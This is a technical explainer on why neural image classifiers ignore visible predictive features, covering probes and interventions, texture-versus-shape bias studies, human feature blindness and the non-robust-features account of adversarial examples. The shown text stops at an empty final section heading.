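# Why neural networks leave visible features unused: capacity limits, optimisation difficulty and what they imply for adversarial examples

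## What it means for a network to use a feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows. The most successful classifiers are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets these weights using labelled pictures. Most photographs contain several cues to their label. For example, a person can identify a dog by its ears, muzzle, coat or surroundings. A trained network often relies on one or two such cues and ignores the rest, even when the ignored cues are clearly visible and would have given the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows on grassland but not on a beach, because they learned to use grass as a cue for "cow".

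The two most discussed explanations for why networks leave visible features unused are that the network lacks the capacity to hold all the features, and that gradient descent, the procedure that sets the weights, fails to find them or stops before it does. Other explanations attribute the behaviour to the training pictures or to the quantity that training minimises. Which explanation is correct matters for understanding adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer, and for any account that explains a network's errors by the features it relied on. None of these explanations can be tested until "use" is clearly defined.

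### A classifier of cats and dogs

A network trained to label photographs "cat" or "dog" might have three features that help to tell the animals apart: ear shape, fur texture and background, since most of the dogs in its training photographs are outdoors and most of the cats indoors. The network passes the pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer except the last computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them, such as a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations. The last layer computes only a weighted sum, which is a single score called the logit. A positive logit means "dog" and a negative one "cat". The formula 1/(1 + exp(−logit)) converts the logit into a probability of "dog", so a logit of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 5 gives 99.3%. With more than two classes, the network has one logit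 per class, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. With y = +1 for a dog and y = −1 for a cat, the usual loss for one photograph is log(1 + exp(−y × logit)). *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) uses this form of cross-entropy. The loss is close to zero when the logit has the right sign and a large magnitude, and it grows with the magnitude when the sign is wrong. Gradient descent computes, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times.

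During training, each photograph changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer. For a photograph of a dog, that probability is 0.5 at a logit of 0 and 0.007 at a logit of 5. Photographs that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore have almost no further effect on the weights.

### Predictive, encoded, used

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function from the input to a real number. "How floppy the ears are" is a feature, and so is an unnamed weighted sum of four hundred pixels. A visible feature is one that people can see and would use to name the object. Three questions arise about any feature, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

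Whether a feature is predictive is a fact about the data. Ilyas and colleagues measure this by rescaling the feature to mean zero and variance one, then averaging its value times the label y, which is +1 or −1. If floppy ears count as +1 and pointed ears as −1, and the sign matches the label in 95% of photographs of each animal, the average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A background that matches in 70% scores 0.4. Another test is to train a network on the feature alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020), using nine broad classes of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They blotted out the objects and trained networks on what remained. These networks reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, so the backgrounds carry information about the label.

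Correlation can be measured only for a feature that someone has written down, and they may have written down only its parts. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) uses artificial data with a feature that depends on an exclusive-or of input bits (true when exactly one of two bits is on). No single bit correlates with the label, so checking the inputs one at a time would find nothing. Correlation also depends on the particular collection of pictures, and new photographs of dogs on sofas would change it. It doesn't show which feature a network will use, either. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where shape, size and position all gave the answer. The network used position, which they discovered only when they moved the shapes.

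A network encodes a feature when the feature's value can be read from its activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the standard tool for testing this, the linear probe. The experimenter freezes the network, records one layer's activations for many photographs, and trains a separate linear classifier to predict the feature from them, such as whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The experimenter then measures the classifier's accuracy on new photographs. Because the network's last layer is also linear, the network's output could in principle use any feature that a linear probe can read just below that layer.

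A probe measures how accessible a feature is, not whether the information is present. Alain and Bengio put probes for the ImageNet classes into ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output, even though later layers contain no information about the picture that isn't already in the pixels.

High probe accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the feature from the network. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews a control by Hewitt and Liang, who gave the probe randomly assigned labels that it could only memorise. If a probe does almost as well on these as on the real labels, its accuracy reveals little about the network.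 Low accuracy may mean that the feature is missing or, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, that the probe is too simple to read it.

Even a well-controlled probe does not show whether a network uses a feature. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest model with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% when the same model was trained on as many sentences of mixed tense. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the model started with. A cat-and-dog network could likewise carry "outdoors" in its activations without using it.

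A feature is used when a change in that feature, with all else held fixed, changes the network's output. The test is an intervention: put the same dog in a living room and compare the logits. It is safer to compare logits than labels. Suppose the network computes

logit = 3 × ears + 1 × fur + 0.2 × background,

where each feature is +1 for its dog-like value and −1 for its cat-like one. A typical dog scores 4.2. With cat-like fur it scores 2.2, and the probability of "dog" drops from 98.5% to 90%. The label stays the same, and in this network no change of fur alone could ever alter it. A test that counts changed labels would report that the network ignores fur.

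It is hard to change one feature while holding all else fixed. Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of their photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A standard ResNet-50 classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, 82.3% of the objects on backgrounds from the *same* class, and 76.3% of those on backgrounds from random classes. The first drop presumably occurs because cutting and pasting leaves traces. The second, of 6 points, is the effect of a misleading background. That effect was 14.3 points for a ResNet-50 trained only on pictures of the nine classes. An average can also hide a feature that determines how some pictures are classified and is irrelevant to the rest.

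Experimenters can also intervene on the activations. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches plus one summary vector, to count black shapes. They copied activations from the run on one picture into the run on another and checked whether the answer changed to match. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary vector with over 90% accuracy, yet copying that vector had no effect on the answer until the final layers. Probes read the count poorly from the middle-layer patches that contained shapes, but copying those patches changed the answer. A failed probe therefore does not prove that the network leaves a feature unused, and a successful intervention shows that some part of the network matters without showing what information it carries. This was one network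 on very simple images, but *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model. Deleting the components that both a probe and the model's output depend on flipped the output far more often than deleting components that only the probe read.

### Why a predictive feature goes unused

Suppose, then, that ear shape is predictive and that changing the ears does nothing to the logit. At least five explanations are open.

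A network may leave a feature unused because it is too small. Its capacity is how many features, or how complex a function, a network of its size can represent, and a network with room for only two of three cues leaves out the least useful one. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap (superposition), so capacity is not just the number of units. Capacity also limits which individual features a network can extract. Hermann and Lampinen measure a feature's difficulty by the simplest network that can extract it, and by that measure an exclusive-or is beyond any single linear layer, however long it trains.

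Optimisation difficulty is another possible reason: the network may be large enough to compute a feature such as ear shape, but gradient descent never finds the weights that would do so. The feature then stays unused even when no other cue predicts the label. To distinguish this from a lack of capacity, one has to show that such weights exist, for instance by writing them by hand.

Gradient starvation can happen even when the network is large and the unused feature is easy to learn. If the network learns fur texture first, and fur alone brings every training photograph to a logit of 5 on the correct side, the gradient available for learning about ears falls to just over 1% of its original size. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. They compare this with blocking in animals, in which an animal that has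 learned that a light predicts food may fail to learn that a second, equally reliable signal also predicts it.

The earlier layers may instead compute ear shape while the last layer gives it a weight near zero. A probe can then detect ear shape in the earlier layers, but intervening on it barely changes the network's output. To use ear shape, such a network needs only a new final layer.

Finally, the data or the objective may give no reason to use the feature. Perhaps the training photographs are full of dogs with pointed ears, or perhaps fur is enough to classify every animal and the objective rewards only correct answers on similar pictures. This case is hard to distinguish from starvation, because a second reliable cue nearly always lowers cross-entropy a little further. Xiao and colleagues show that training data can strongly affect which features a network uses. After training on objects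 with randomly assigned backgrounds, a network scored only 15% on backgrounds alone, and it did 17.3 points better than a normally trained network when objects appeared on random backgrounds. That result does not favour the data explanation over the others, because all of them predict that a network will drop a cue that has stopped being informative.

An experimenter can distinguish between the explanations by changing one thing at a time. The last column of the table assumes that the new final layer is trained on photographs where ear shape determines the label.

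| Reason for disuse | Wider network | Longer training | Changed data | New final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Ears come into use | No change | Some gain if fewer cues compete for room | Little or no change |
| Optimisation difficulty | Unclear; more units may include a luckier start | Possibly a late gain | No gain from removing other cues; easier examples may help | Little or no change |
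| Gradient starvation | No change | Slow gain or none | Ears come into use once fur stops predicting the label | Gain only as far as ears are already encoded |
| Encoded with little weight | No change | Little change | Gain if ears become decisive | Ears come into use |
| No reason in data or objective | No change | No change | Ears come into use once they improve the objective | Gain only if ears are encoded by accident |

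Some of these predictions coincide. Removing fur as a cue can help both a small network and a starved one, so an experiment that changes the data needs to be paired with one that changes the width. Morwani and colleagues analyse networks with one hidden layer and infinitely many units, on data where one input coordinate separates the classes perfectly with a straight boundary and others do so with a more complicated one. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, if gradient descent converges, the network depends only on the straight-boundary coordinate. This is an extreme case of simplicity bias, the tendency to rely on the simplest predictive feature. A shortage of units cannot be the cause in these networks, and longer training would not help because the theorem describes the end point of training. Experiments are needed to find out whether deep networks of ordinary size behave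 the same way.

Besides size, a network's architecture affects which features it uses. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes networks trained on collages of two pictures, either of which was enough to determine the label. Changing the activation function shifted learning towards one picture or the other. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how predictive a feature is from how available it is to a given network, and finds that a network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. So if widening a network doesn't make it use a feature, that result by itself does not show that gradient descent is at fault, because the architecture may have made the feature hard to learn.

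### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. An attacker can make one by holding the network's weights fixed and adjusting the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The perturbation budget is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. A predictive feature is robust if it stays predictive under the worst change within that budget, and non-robust if such a change can reverse its correlation with the label. Floppy ears would probably survive a faint change to every pixel, whereas a faint regularity in the fur might not. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples exploit real but non-robust features. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the loss under the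 worst permitted change. For each photograph, the procedure searches for the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, then updates the weights using the perturbed photograph and its original label. Because this changes the objective, relying on a feature that reduced the ordinary loss can increase the new one.

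## Image classifiers that go by texture where people go by shape

A network could recognise the cat in an ordinary photograph by its outline or its fur. Testing which cue it uses requires pictures in which the two conflict. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made such pictures and showed them to people and networks.

### A cat with elephant skin

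The study started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and knife, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture was a patch of skin or fur. For a manufactured object, it was often many of the same object side by side, such as bottles. The study included only pictures that all four networks classified correctly, so each network could recognise the objects and the textures when they were shown separately.

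They then used style transfer to combine the pictures into 1,280 images, including one of a cat with elephant skin. Style transfer adjusts an image until its activations inside a neural network match the layout of one picture and the texture statistics of another. These statistics record which activations occur together but not where, so they preserve the pattern of elephant skin but not the elephant's outline.

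Ten people took the main test. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise meant to limit further processing. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The four networks were all convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, and all had been trained on ImageNet.

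The measure, called shape bias, is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias after the experimenters told them to ignore the shapes and click on the texture.

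Geirhos and colleagues had also tried silhouettes and edge drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. Those results are harder to interpret, because a line drawing resembles almost nothing in ImageNet and a network might fail on it for that reason alone. Style transfer keeps more of the statistics of a natural photograph.

To test whether training could change the preference, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the new dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, texture no longer predicts the label, but the outline mostly survives. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%. It also transferred well to ordinary photographs, with the correct label among its top five guesses for 82.6% of them, compared with 92.9% for a network trained on the original pictures. That second network transferred poorly to the repainted pictures, reaching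 only 16.4%.

The same study suggests why ordinary training might favour texture. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and not their arrangement, still reached 70% top-five accuracy on ImageNet, but only 10% on Stylized-ImageNet. Local detail is enough to classify most of ImageNet, so training on it does little to make a network use overall shape.

### Where the preference comes from

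A preference for texture could still mean that gradient descent has trouble learning shape. To test this, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, labelled by shape in some runs and by texture in others. One dataset consisted of Navon figures, large letters made of small copies of another letter. Their "shape" and "texture" come from the same alphabet and carry equal information. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it with less data and in less time.

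The way training pictures are cropped may also contribute to the texture bias. Standard ImageNet training cuts out a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A piece that small may show an animal's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then returned to random crops and added other changes one at a time, each to half of the training pictures. The table shows the cumulative effect. The middle columns give the share of all conflict images that the network labelled by shape and by texture.

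| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Labelled by shape | Labelled by texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes to 75% of pictures | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
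| + three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of images labelled by shape more than tripled, so the change is more than a loss of sensitivity to texture. Accuracy on human-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%.

The training objective made less difference. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on several tasks that need no labels, froze the convolutional layers and fitted a new classifier on top. Predicting how far a picture had been rotated gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. Another task gave only 14.4%. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar activations to differently altered copies of one picture, reached 37.0%. But training with labels reached 40.4% with the same alterations, so they probably account for most of SimCLR's advantage.

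Changing the architecture also had little effect. Shape bias was 20.2% for a ResNet-50 with attention in place of convolution, 23.2% for its convolutional counterpart, and 20.3% for CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual cortex. Architecture does have some effect, since among 16 high-performing networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have a higher shape bias. But all of these differences are small compared with the increase from 22% to 81% that new training data produced in a single architecture.

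Network size does not explain the preference for texture well either. Geirhos and colleagues found it in a very deep network, a very wide one and a heavily compressed one, though the comparison is rough because these networks differ in more than size. Stronger evidence comes from ResNet-50, which classifies by shape after training on Stylized-ImageNet, so it can represent enough about shape to do so.

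A weaker version of the capacity explanation is still possible, in which the network can use either cue but lacks the capacity to use both fully. The table's last column is consistent with this, since accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points as shape bias rose. But the drop could equally be due to the many dog breeds in ImageNet that have similar outlines. A network that relies less on coat texture will confuse more of them, whatever its capacity. Geirhos and colleagues avoided the loss by training on ordinary and repainted pictures together and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones. The resulting network reached 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above the standard network's 76.1%, but this figure doesn't show how much it still relied on shape after fine-tuning.

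Hermann and colleagues also tested whether networks that classify by texture still encode shape. They trained linear probes to classify either the shape or the texture of conflict images, with chance accuracy at 6.25%. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, probe accuracy was 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture. In ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Accuracy for shape fell in the layers closer to the output. So the networks encode a good deal of information about shape that has little influence on their answers, and the same is true of other features.

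The experiments make it unlikely that these networks are too small to compute shape or that gradient descent cannot find it. They do not distinguish between the other three of the five explanations for disuse, which are gradient starvation, too little weight on shape in the last layers, and too little reward for shape from the objective. All three predict that the networks will start using shape once texture stops predicting the label, as they did after training on Stylized-ImageNet.

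### Doubts about the measure

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network is right. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network which gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right receives the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%. They also found that many of the conflict images are hard to read. When people named the texture, agreement between raters was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for shape. Networks choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels picked the right shape for just 4% of the images and the right texture for 21%. These low scores are hidden in the usual test because it allows only 16 categories.

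Another problem is that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test with the background texture removed. This change raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images had raised it on the original test. The networks' weights stayed the same, so the score partly reflects how much texture each picture contains.

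Kim and colleagues built a replacement from 6,000 images, each showing either a clean shape or a clean texture, and scored networks by how high the correct label ranked among all their guesses. On this test ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference. On the older images it was 0.77. They take the lower figure as the more accurate one. But the new test measures how well a network recognises each cue when the other is absent, while the old one measures which cue decides the answer when they conflict. A network could recognise shape and texture equally well alone and still go by texture whenever both are present, and the probe results suggest something of this kind. The early figures are therefore evidence about which cue networks use in pictures where the two conflict, but not evidence that networks cannot recognise shapes.

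The measured effect of adversarial training also depends on the test. On the older images, adversarially trained networks shifted more towards shape than networks whose training was designed to promote shape. On the new benchmark, the adversarially trained networks showed no significant shift and had not become more sensitive to either cue. A higher shape bias after adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to use the features people use.

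### What larger models changed

The original figures of 17% to 43% come from networks published between 2012 and 2015. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape bias of 60% for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a much larger vision-language model that learned to match pictures with captions from a huge collection of web images. Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had adapted to classify pictures, had already reached 99%, slightly above the human figure, which closed the gap between people and the best models on this measure.

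Models with a human-like shape bias can still make quite different mistakes from people. The usual measure of this is error consistency,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share that their accuracies alone would produce by chance. If two observers are each right 80% of the time, chance gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually coincide on 84% of images, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. On a benchmark of distorted and stylised pictures, the error consistency between people and OpenCLIP was 0.28. For Imagen it was 0.31, despite a shape bias of 99%.

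Wolff and colleagues suspected that Imagen scored highly because it shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. So they blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP. Its shape bias rose steadily with the amount of blur, and its error consistency with people peaked at 0.37. They describe this as halving the remaining gap to the consistency between people, which implies a human figure of about 0.43 to 0.46. OpenCLIP's weights had not changed, so it could already use shape, but fine texture had been outweighing it. However, error consistency also depends on accuracy, because a model that is much better than people at reading distorted pictures cannot share all their errors.

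Other recent measurements also show that a gap remains. *LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistencies between 0.15 and 0.45 for several families of vision models on a newer set of distorted images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that people are more consistent with each other than with almost every model in its comparison.

The newer models differ from the old ones in training data and objective as well as in size, so their greater use of shape may not be due to capacity alone. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested many models on objects whose outlines had been broken into fragments. Accuracy correlated strongly with the number of training images (0.81) and much less with computation per image (0.33). Large models usually have large training sets, so these correlations can't fully separate the effects of size and data, but they suggest that data matters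 more. Language may also contribute. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), adding language guidance during training shifted image networks from texture towards shape on a small conflict dataset.

A single percentage also hides variation between objects. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that the balance between shape and texture varies considerably between categories. A model with a shape bias of 60% may go by shape for nearly all images in one category and by texture for most images in another.

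### Photographs that nobody altered

Conflict images are artificial, and a network might handle real photographs differently. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of photographs that classifiers get wrong. The photographs are unmodified, whereas the term "adversarial example" usually refers to an altered image. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the makers of ImageNet-A ran user-uploaded photographs through a ResNet-50 and discarded those it classified correctly or got wrong with low confidence. They also removed pictures with several objects, which left 7,500 photographs in 200 classes.

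This filter selects against shortcuts. If a network recognises a kind of animal by its usual colour, coat or surroundings, the filter removes photographs in which that cue gives the right answer and keeps those in which it is missing or suggests another class. A person who goes by shape may find the remaining photographs easy.

ResNet-50 scores 0% by construction, because the filter kept only photographs that it confidently misclassified, so the score doesn't measure how often it fails on photographs in general. The poor scores of ImageNet classifiers with other architectures are more informative, because their errors were not used to choose the photographs. Networks with quite different designs evidently share many errors, as one would expect if they had learned the same cues from the same training photographs. By the same logic, a later model with different training data should score higher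 even if it relies on shortcuts of its own, since the filter targeted the mistakes of one older network. The scores show only that a classifier was wrong, so attributing a particular error to texture, colour or background still requires changing that cue and testing the classifier again.

### People leave features unused too

All these comparisons assume that people use the features they can see. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) tested that assumption with objects that nobody had seen before. Each object consisted of coloured patches arranged in five straight segments and belonged to one of five categories. The object's shape, determined by the arrangement of the segments, predicted its category. So did a second feature, which varied between experiments: a patch of a particular colour at a particular place, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches,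 or the colour of the whole object.

In each experiment, 25 adults saw 300 training images for one second each, with feedback after every answer, and were tested on blocks of new images. Some test images showed only the shape, while others had randomly scattered segments and kept only the second feature. Guessing would give 20% correct answers.

When the second feature was the patch, the segment colour or the patch size, people learned only the shape, and they scored between 20% and 24% on images without one. Even when shape appeared in only 80% of training images and the other feature in all of them, people scored only 18% to 24% on the other feature. More people used colour when it applied to the whole figure. When shape and colour were equally reliable, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour, and when shape was less reliable, only 7 relied mainly on shape. Hardly anyone used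 both, although an ideal statistical learner would have.

A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the same kinds of image did the opposite, relying more on the non-shape feature when the two cues were equally reliable. When the non-shape feature became more reliable, the network used it almost exclusively, and in most experiments its accuracy on shape alone fell close to chance. This happened even when the network started with a shape bias from training on Stylized-ImageNet. With 49 of its 50 layers frozen, that network still relied on the non-shape feature once it was more predictive. Its activations evidently still contained the non-shape information despite the earlier shape bias, and a new final layer was enough to use it.

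Competition from shape does not fully explain the human results. In a further experiment the objects had no consistent shape, and ten people tried to learn each of the other features over 500 trials. They scored 98.7% with the overall colour and 52.4% with patch size, but 21.5% with segment colour and 17.5% with the patch. The network learned all four. Malhotra and colleagues then told new participants which feature to look for, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time and raised the pay. People still did no better than guessing on the patch and the segment colour.

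In a pilot study, people who had just seen a highlighted patch could point to the same position in a new image, typically missing its centre by only a quarter of the patch's width, so poor eyesight wasn't the problem. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in memory. To learn the segment rule, a person has to hold five colours in mind and compare them with the colours in earlier members of the same category, which may be more than visual working memory can store. If so, people leave the feature unused because their capacity is limited, whereas the network has capacity to spare for this task.

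The comparison has limits. The participants brought a lifetime of recognising objects by shape and had only 300 or 500 trials, while the network trained repeatedly on 2,000 images until its loss stopped falling. Malhotra and colleagues accept that much longer training might have led some people to use patch size. The objects were also far simpler than a dog or a chair. Still, the experiments show that people can fail to use a feature even when it is large enough to see and perfectly predictive.

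The coloured patch therefore meets only half the definition of a visible feature, because people can see it but would not use it to name the object. In a photograph of a dog, people can see the angle of its shadow or the number of dark spots on its left ear, but they would normally use neither to identify it as a dog. So a network that ignores much of what people can see may be doing nothing unusual. The relevant comparison is with the smaller set of features that people use, and identifying those features requires the same kind of intervention on people as on networks.

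The distinction also affects what one can infer about adversarial examples, because a feature that networks use and people don't may still be visible to people. People see elephant skin and coloured patches without difficulty, for example, and still go by shape. Differences in behaviour between people and networks are therefore not enough to show that networks use imperceptible features. Showing that would require experiments in which the predictive pattern is too faint for anyone to see.

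## Classifiers that learn from patterns people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues claimed that ordinary photographs contain patterns too faint for people to notice, that these patterns predict the labels of new photographs, and that adversarial examples work by changing these patterns. They tested this by rebuilding training sets so that either mainly the faint patterns or mainly the noticeable ones predicted the correct label.

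The claim contradicted a common view that adversarial examples are "bugs", accidents of a particular network such as overfitting to noise in its training set. If bugs were the whole cause, better-fitted networks would stop being vulnerable. But training a network only for accuracy favours the use of any feature that helps with classification, so the vulnerability will remain if the perturbations change such features. Both causes can operate at once, and Ilyas and colleagues state that their findings do not rule out bugs.

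### When a feature counts as robust

The definitions build on the measure of a predictive feature used for floppy ears. With f(x) for the feature's rescaled value on a picture x and y for the label, a feature is ρ-useful, for some positive ρ, if

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data distribution. It is γ-robustly useful, for some positive γ, if

E[lowest value of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

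where δ ranges over all perturbations within the budget. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero and fails the second even when γ is zero.

For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that the second quantity equals the ordinary usefulness minus the largest change that the budget allows. A feature with a usefulness of 0.9 that an attacker can move by 0.1 keeps 0.8 and is robust. A feature with the same usefulness that the attacker can move by 3 falls to −2.1 and is not robust. Both are equally useful on unaltered photographs, and an ordinary loss does not distinguish between them.

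Robustness therefore depends on how large a perturbation is allowed. Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They measured a perturbation by the square root of the sum of the squared changes to a picture's 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1. They usually set the limit at 0.5. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that size changes each value by less than 1% of its range.

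The definitions are connected to human vision only through the perturbation budget, which is chosen to be so small that people still name the original object. People therefore cannot be relying on any feature the perturbation reversed. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may lack the visual acuity to see such features, or may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. The second suggestion resembles the memory limit that Malhotra and colleagues proposed for their coloured segments.

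Goh also found a flaw in the definitions. A mixture of a robust, predictive feature and a fragile one unrelated to the label would still correlate with the label, and an attacker could reverse that correlation through the fragile part. The mixture would count as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive value came from the robust part. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. The definitions alone therefore establish very little, and the claim depends on the experiments.

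### Rebuilding the training set

To make their "robust dataset", Ilyas and colleagues first adversarially trained a network. For each training photograph, they picked a second photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's activations just below the last layer matched those for the first. They gave the adjusted photograph the first one's label. Any feature the network did not use should have kept its value from the second photograph, and that value had no connection with the label. They made a "non-robust dataset" in the same way from an ordinary network, and its pictures tend to look like the randomly chosen photographs.

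They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs. The last two columns show accuracy under attack at two perturbation sizes.

| Training | No attack | Size 0.25 | Size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
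| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the robust dataset classified 48.2% of pictures correctly under the weaker attack, compared with 4.5% for a network trained the same way on the original photographs. Training data therefore affects vulnerability even when the training procedure stays ordinary. In the robust dataset, the robust network's features were almost the only ones that predicted the label, and gradient descent learned enough of them to reach 85.4% accuracy, so neither capacity limits nor optimisation difficulty had made them unlearnable. But some network had already learned these features, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary network could learn visible features that no network uses.

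It is unclear how robust the resulting networks are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the procedure and tested the networks with AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks. Accuracy was 18.9% for perturbations of size 0.5 and about 12% when the attacker could instead change every colour value by up to 4/255. Randomly flipping and cropping the training pictures raised accuracy under the first attack from 8.2% to 19.5%. Training on the dataset therefore removes some of the vulnerability, but much less than adversarial training does.

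The second pair of datasets tests the faint patterns more directly. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training photograph, found a perturbation of size at most 0.5 that made an ordinary network assign the photograph to that class, and labelled the perturbed photograph with the target. A picture that still looked like a cat might therefore be labelled "ship". The target was random in the random-label dataset, but in the shifted-label dataset it was always the next class in a fixed order, so every cat received the same wrong label.

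To a person, all the labels in the shifted-label dataset and most of those in the random-label dataset look wrong. Networks trained on these datasets still classified many unaltered test photographs correctly. Restricted ImageNet, in the last column, groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. Its budget was 3.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
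|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give accuracies of 10% and 11%. The networks did about as well on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, scoring 55% after training on the random-label set and 44% after training on the shifted-label set. The perturbations must therefore have contained something that also appears in unaltered photographs of the target class. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, accuracy fell to 25.2% and 5.8% respectively.

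An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, perhaps because both networks have learned similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on shifted-label pictures made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were the ones the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often, which is consistent with this explanation.

### Whether the faint patterns carried the label

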